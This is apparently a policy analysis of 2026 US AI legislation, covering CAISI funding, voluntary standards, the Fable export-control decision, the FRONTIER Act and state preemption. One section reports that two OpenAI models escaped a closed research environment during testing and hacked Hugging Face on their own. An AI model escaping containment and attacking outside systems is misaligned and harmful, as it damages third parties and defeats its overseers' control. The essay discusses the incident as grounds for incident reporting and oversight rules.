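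On April 21, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its Commerce, Justice, and Science subcommittee (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for more money for NIST and CAISI but named no figure. The signatories include Carnegie Mellon University, Workday and several AI safety groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had endorsed the 2024 bill, did not sign. Their support might have influenced appropriators more than that of most signatories.

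In July Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a full committee hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", because the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector. He went further than he had in January, but did not commit the administration to requesting a particular sum. Obernolte said CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure the day before that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to FedScoop, Lofgren had said at the markup that she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

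Nobody has published a cost estimate that shows why the center should get $100 million rather than $50 million or $200 million. It is easier to show that $10 million is too little. H.R. 9363 would make the center responsible for classified testing, foreign comparisons, work on standards, and now agents and automated research. Britain already gives its counterpart almost six times as much as CAISI gets. Obernolte could strengthen his case by asking NIST to estimate the cost of each duty.

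### Where things stood in early December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, H.R. 9363 was not publicly known to have advanced beyond committee approval. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Later that month, in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), News From The States judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the midterm elections, a weak one on AI's electricity costs.

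Lofgren said after the markup that she hoped the House would take up all ten of the committee's AI bills before the end of the Congress. But *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Zoe Lofgren, 2026) also includes a complaint that Republicans kept some Democratic proposals out of the markup by threatening to drop the bills concerned. The vote on CAISI was unanimous, but the agreement behind the wider package was more fragile than the vote totals suggest.

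H.R. 9363 also competes with other bills that have sections on CAISI, including S. 3952 in the Senate and H.R. 8516 in the House. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a much larger one, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Splitting off the CAISI provisions was sensible because it produced a bill that every voting member of the committee could support, but small bills like this rarely get floor time.

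The defense act is again the obvious alternative. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in July by only 216–212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and in mid-October the Senate's version had still not gone beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke. Congress does use the defense act to govern AI, but largely the military's own AI. The previous year's act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, by the count of LawAI, a legal research institute, including one that created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI. The fiscal 2027 drafts cover autonomous weapons and AI procurement, among other subjects. Negotiators kept the NAII Act in the final text in 2020 and could still add the CAISI bill this time, but the NAII Act had the advantage of already being in the House's version.

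Funding for fiscal 2027 was also unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the bill that covers NIST on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill's total at $81.06 billion, and $100 million for CAISI would be about an eighth of one percent of that. A temporary funding law keeps agencies open until December 11. Such laws usually continue the previous year's rates, so CAISI probably began the fiscal year with no increase.

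H.R. 9363 will expire, as H.R. 9497 did, if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. The incoming Democratic majority could reintroduce it quickly, and if Lofgren becomes chair, the committee's leader will have already backed the $100 million figure. She would face the same appropriators' ceiling, if Transformer is right about it, and the same need for floor time in both chambers. She could most easily change the schedule. The committee approved its first bill with under four months of the Congress left and its second with just over six. A bill approved in the spring of 2027 would have more than a year and a half left, and Congress could attach it to either of two defense acts in that time.

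## Are voluntary standards enough for frontier AI risk?

Voluntary standards are probably not enough by themselves. In 2026 voluntary testing helped find flaws in frontier models, but it gave nobody a dependable way to act on them. When the Trump administration became alarmed about one model's hacking ability, it used export controls, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. By July the subcommittee's chairman was sponsoring a bill that would impose binding rules on the largest developers. The standards-first approach still has strengths, and the bill borrows from it.

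### The case for standards first

Regulators need a way to test whether a model complies with a rule. If Congress banned the release of any model that gives serious help to hackers, developers and regulators would need an agreed way to measure that help. With a poor measure, the law would block harmless models or let dangerous ones through. A new Illinois law illustrates the problem by requiring frontier developers to be audited under "generally accepted auditing standards". Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that such vague terms cannot guarantee a working audit system.

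This is a good reason to start measuring early, but a weaker one for delaying every rule until the measuring is done. Some duties need hardly any measurement. A company can report the theft of its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) without an agreed benchmark, and it can publish the results of whatever safety tests it ran.

Voluntary guidance can also change faster than regulation, because NIST does not have to go through formal rulemaking or defend its advice in court, but this advantage may be small in practice. NIST took two years to write the AI RMF, and AI agents came into wide use after it had finished. Obernolte's binding bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require officials to write their main rules within 180 days and review the requirements for safety frameworks every year.

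Companies may be more open with an agency that cannot punish them. A developer that finds a worrying ability in an unreleased model can ask CAISI's scientists about it without starting an enforcement case. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the center, although no law required them to.

But companies with a lot to hide have the least reason to be frank. Bullock points to xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. A company that discloses the minimum when the law requires disclosure is unlikely to disclose more voluntarily. However, xAI did agree to let CAISI test its models, so a company that tells the public little may still cooperate with government scientists.

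The full committee's 29–0 vote for the CAISI bill shows the political advantage of voluntary standards. Members can support voluntary testing without settling how far government should control AI companies. But that agreement has so far not produced a law on CAISI, and the FRONTIER Act also has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Critics' strongest objection is that a company can ignore a voluntary standard without penalty. "The frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails," wrote Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge, whose analysis appears in *ICYMI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Supporters can answer that customers and state laws often give companies a reason to comply.

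That answer works better for ordinary products than for frontier risks. A bank will notice if its chatbot gives customers wrong answers, and can demand a better chatbot. It loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a water company, so it has little reason to pay for protection against that. The people at risk may have no dealings with the developer.

### CAISI's small part in the Fable decision

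In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The White House at first responded with a voluntary program. An executive order in early June called for testing frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release, and put the National Security Agency, rather than CAISI, in charge of the testing.

On June 12 the administration stopped relying on cooperation and used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

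CAISI had only a peripheral role in this decision. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, who leads the center, received a briefing on the model's abilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI's role was also peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

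This account comes largely from press reports and unnamed sources, and the officials may have paid more attention to CAISI's tests than outsiders realize. The public has no good way to check, because the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments that month.

The government saw a danger and acted without a new law, which defenders of the existing system could count as a success. But the government seems to have been unprepared, and it relied on legal powers that nobody had designed for AI models. Anthropic had no established process for contesting the decision. Bullock calls the result "a de facto licensing regime". Companies that prefer voluntary standards to regulation should worry, because a voluntary system did not protect Anthropic from compulsion or give it rules about when compulsion would come or how to end it.

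### What does the British institute have that CAISI lacks?

The UK AI Security Institute, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and, according to Transformer, more than three times its staff. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies kept confidential, so these lists are better evidence of each institute's public contribution than of its technical skill.

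Neither institute has powers of legal compulsion, so those powers cannot explain the difference. Funding probably explains part of it, because a larger staff can test more models for longer. But more funding would not have given CAISI a say in the decision about Fable, because its staff had apparently already tested the model and more senior people decided without relying on them.

CAISI lacked political standing at the time. The White House removed its new leader after four days. By contrast, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, is a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency. The British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work.

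Congress can fund CAISI more easily than it can give the center influence. H.R. 9363 would include CAISI's director in White House discussions of AI policy, but officials could still ignore the director's advice. A statute and a larger staff would make the center harder to dismiss, though legislation may not be able to do more than that.

The power to compel developers becomes important once testers find a flaw, but neither institute can make a developer fix one or postpone a release. The British arrangement depends on companies continuing to cooperate, even when a finding would cost them a lot of money.

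### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Politico's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026) reported that two of OpenAI's most advanced models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face on their own.

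The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a government check before public release might not have prevented it. A voluntary standard for containing models during tests might have helped, but OpenAI already had strong reasons to contain its models, and there is no sign that it had rejected such a standard. The attack is better evidence for prompt reporting and outside checks on developers' internal work than for the view that companies refuse good advice.

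OpenAI disclosed its part although no federal AI law required it to, but legislators had to ask for much of the detail. Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam and other members wrote to the company on August 10. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later sent 16 questions of his own and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Hugging Face's AI policy manager, Ian Reynolds, called for standard disclosure requirements.

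Ted Lieu, who had co-led the House AI task force, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. The draft is dated July 13, so the attack gave the bill publicity but did not inspire it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that the draft generally excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack.

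### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had started working on binding requirements before the attack. They released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it something close to a regulator, with the power to license the organizations that audit developers.

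The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. After seven weeks of objections and advice, the sponsors introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with narrower preemption.

The new bill covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company's duties increase with its revenue and AI spending, both counted over the previous three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, and each company must also meet the duties of the tiers below its own.

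| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a government-licensed organization to assess continually whether safeguards are adequate |

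The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. "Loss of control" of a model counts as an incident, with no general exception for testing, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. Large developers would also have to send the government regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

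Most violations could each cost up to $1 million per day. A week's delay would be a minor expense for a very large developer, but a year-long violation could cost $365 million.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model, or restrict its use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would last up to 90 days. It could continue after that only if the secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing and then go to court.

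No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on those grounds. This looks like a direct response to the Fable episode, though a president could still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

The bill has weaknesses even for people who want binding rules. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a company may build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would not apply. A very large developer would have to answer its assessor's recommendations in writing, but no provision plainly requires the company to carry them out. Officials might be able to fill that gap by regulation. Bullock criticized the June draft for a similar omission and doubted that courts would accept a broad reading of the agency's powers.

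Voluntary standards would still have a role, because developers would have to explain how their frameworks incorporate widely accepted practices, which NIST could help write. The bill gives the new powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so CAISI could keep testing models without becoming a regulator. That division seems sensible because companies could still speak freely to CAISI while another official would have the power to act.

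### Which committee has the bill?

The House referred H.R. 9925 primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and additionally to the Science Committee for the parts in its jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As of early September, the record showed no markup by either committee. Subramanyam, a cosponsor, said in August that he wanted a September markup and hoped to add explicit rules on containing models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as H.R. 9363.

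Obernolte, Subramanyam and a third sponsor, Scott Franklin, took part in the subcommittee's January hearing on the AI Action Plan. So some of the people most involved in the standards-first approach now support binding duties, but another committee must approve those duties.

Think tanks have mostly judged Congress and particular bills, not the Science Committee. Bullock complains that most federal AI legislation is inoffensive, and mocks bills for "convening a multi-stakeholder process to consider the development of a process". That criticism fits some of the committee's work, such as the READ AI Models Act, but it would be unfair to blame the committee for the absence of rules that are mostly outside its jurisdiction.

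The FRONTIER Act has had a warmer reception. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says it is worth pursuing because independent evaluation would quickly build expertise beyond "exec branch scrambles". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who favors light regulation, likes its focus on a handful of companies. Trahan's office chose these comments, so they show support from different camps but not the extent of opposition.

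### What would the states lose?

The sharpest objections to the June draft were about its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because states have protected the public while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding state laws.

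Bullock shared enough of this worry to call the draft harmful on balance, despite its strong federal provisions. On this argument, the greatest loss would be the laws that states had not yet written. As models become more dangerous, legislatures may pass measures in 2027 or 2028 that would have been politically impossible in 2026, and the draft would have blocked many of them.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the objection. It would override state requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, including the main parts of laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal act, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause theirs.

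The bill still has two problems, which Congress could fix with a few sentences. The ban on state rules has no start date of its own and would apparently take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. The ban also has no three-year limit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a court could strike down the federal transparency duties and leave the ban on state rules in place.

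The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and it wants a national standard with minimal burdens, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This is a reasonable argument for one set of rules, but it does not settle how strict they should be. Kratsios also warned in January against regulating "hypothetical harms". A model escaping its developer's control has not been hypothetical since July, although the mass casualties that the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent remain hypothetical.

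### Would the rules favor the biggest companies?

OpenAI has proposed its own framework for the federal rules it would have to follow. It published the blueprint on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology.

When a leading developer helps design the rules, it is fair to suspect that they will suit it. Opponents of the June draft called it "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They objected that it blocked state laws, but big companies may also welcome duties that smaller rivals cannot afford. A rule that suits OpenAI can still make AI safer, so it is more useful to ask what the rule would cost a newcomer.

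Franklin argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the FRONTIER Act spares smaller companies because it ties coverage to spending on AI. The Act's text mostly supports his claim. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need an outside auditor until it had spent $1 billion on AI.
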